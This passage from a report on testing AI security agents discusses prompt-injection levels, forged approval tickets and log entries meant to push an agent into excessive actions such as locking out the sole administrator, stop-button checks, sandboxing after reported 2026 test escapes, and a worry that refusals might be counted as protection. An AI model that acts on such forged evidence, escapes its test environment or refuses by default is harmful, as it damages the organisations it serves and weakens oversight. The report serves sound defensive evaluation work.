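These results are encouraging but weak. With no failures in 13 cases, the true failure rate could still be about 21%, and with none in seven, it could be about 35%. In addition, about 10% of verdicts changed for unrelated reasons, which makes a small effect hard to detect. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* itself calls fixed strings a weak test.

*OpenSec* uses three levels of difficulty, from obvious commands to text that fits the situation to complex messages in several steps or languages. A lab should add false evidence that contains no instructions, such as a forged approval ticket for the export. A filter that looks for commands wouldn't catch the ticket, so the agent would have to check whether it was real.

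The lab should also test whether an attacker can make the agent do too much. For example, an attacker might forge a log entry that causes the agent to lock out the retailer's only security administrator during a real attack. If the lab counted only wrongly closed alerts, it would record this as a success for the agent.

### Handing over to a person

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to stop and defer to a person when they are uncertain. The lab can create uncertainty, for example by deleting the logs that show where the customer records went. The agent should then report that it doesn't know. Cai and colleagues allow "unknown" as an answer in their design.

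An agent that handed over every case would never make a dangerous decision, but it wouldn't save the retailer any work. The lab should count unnecessary handovers in harmless cases, just as it counts false positives.

The lab should also test whether the handover helps. One group of analysts could take over the email case with the agent's report, and another could start from the raw logs. If the first group stops the leak in 10 minutes and the second takes 40, the report is useful. The lab should then plant a mistake in some reports, such as the wrong employee's name, and count how many analysts repeat it. If most do, the retailer can't rely on human approval to catch the agent's errors.

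Finally, the analysts should try to stop the agent in the middle of an action, such as locking 400 accounts, to check that the stop button works before the agent finishes.

### Model access and safe test sites

To run these tests well, a lab needs the AI developer to keep one version of the model unchanged throughout, or at least to give notice of changes. Otherwise, the lab could spend weeks on protected runs and then discover that its baseline is no longer valid. The lab also needs access terms that allow it to test other companies' products.

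The tests also need somewhere safe to run, as the escapes from tests in 2026 showed. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, covers tests in which agents have tools, passwords or network access. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse them, issuing passwords that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions or the model's own safeguards.

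The email test needs a mail system that accepts messages to any address but delivers none of them outside the test environment. Otherwise, a model that mistyped the outsider's address could email a stranger. The customer records are invented, but the attack instructions might not be safe to share.

Small labs may not be able to afford such a site, especially for testing alert agents, which requires simulating a whole company. A government or university could build one and rent it to several labs. Each lab should still write its own attacks and answer keys, so that one lab's mistake doesn't affect everyone's results.

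### Money and the right to publish

Suppose a lab tests ten products against 50 attacks, with 299 runs of each attack, and each run takes five minutes. The test would need 149,500 runs and about 12,500 hours. With 50 copies of the test environment, the lab could finish in about ten days, but somebody has to pay for the computers, the model and the people who examine unclear runs. The harmless tasks and unprotected runs would cost extra.

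Vendors could pay a fixed fee into a common fund before testing starts, and a separate body could choose the lab. The lab would then earn the same whether products passed or failed. Vendors that expected to do badly might not pay, so the fund should also cover testing of their products. Large buyers could contribute too. If 100 of them paid $10,000 each, they would raise $1 million for tests that none would fund alone, though each would be tempted to let the others pay. Combining vendors' fees, buyers' contributions and public money is probably the most realistic option, because no single group could end the test by withdrawing.

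The lab should have written permission from both the AI developer and the vendors to publish every result. AMTSO lets testers leave out details that would help attackers, but wants them to keep the original prompts, logs and other records long enough for disputes and independent checks. A second lab could then check whether it would classify a sample of the runs the same way.

### Who should write the rules

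The June draft lists 14 contributors. Seven work for testing labs, six work for security vendors, and one is an individual member. Three of the vendor contributors come from Gen Digital. Three of the lab contributors come from Artifact Security, including Stefan Dumitrascu, who is also AMTSO's president and chief executive. No frontier AI developer is on the list. AMTSO planned to ask experts outside its membership for comments, so AI developers may still have influenced the adopted version.

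Vendors know which attacks their customers face and where a product can connect to an agent. They may also favour rules that reward what their own products do. Testing labs have long experience of resetting systems, counting false positives and settling disputes, but many depend on vendors for their income. Their joint draft covers method well but barely addresses how to get a stable model to test with.

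AI developers could fill that gap. They know when a model has changed, and they may be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate safety filter. They also have a reason to cooperate, since the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many agent security problems lack standard benchmarks. But some AI developers sell their own security tools, and all AI developers would benefit from a rule that counted refusals as protection. They should therefore supply stable models, announce changes and comment publicly on drafts, while the testing labs keep control of the test cases and scoring.

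The list also includes nobody who represents buyers. Their absence matters much more for alert agents than for the email test, where everyone agrees that the customer records shouldn't leave. To score an alert agent, somebody has to decide whether shutting down email for an hour is worse than letting 40 records leak. A vendor or a lab can only guess at the answer, which will differ between a retailer and a hospital. If AMTSO extends its guidelines to security agents, it should bring in buyers before it writes the scoring rules.
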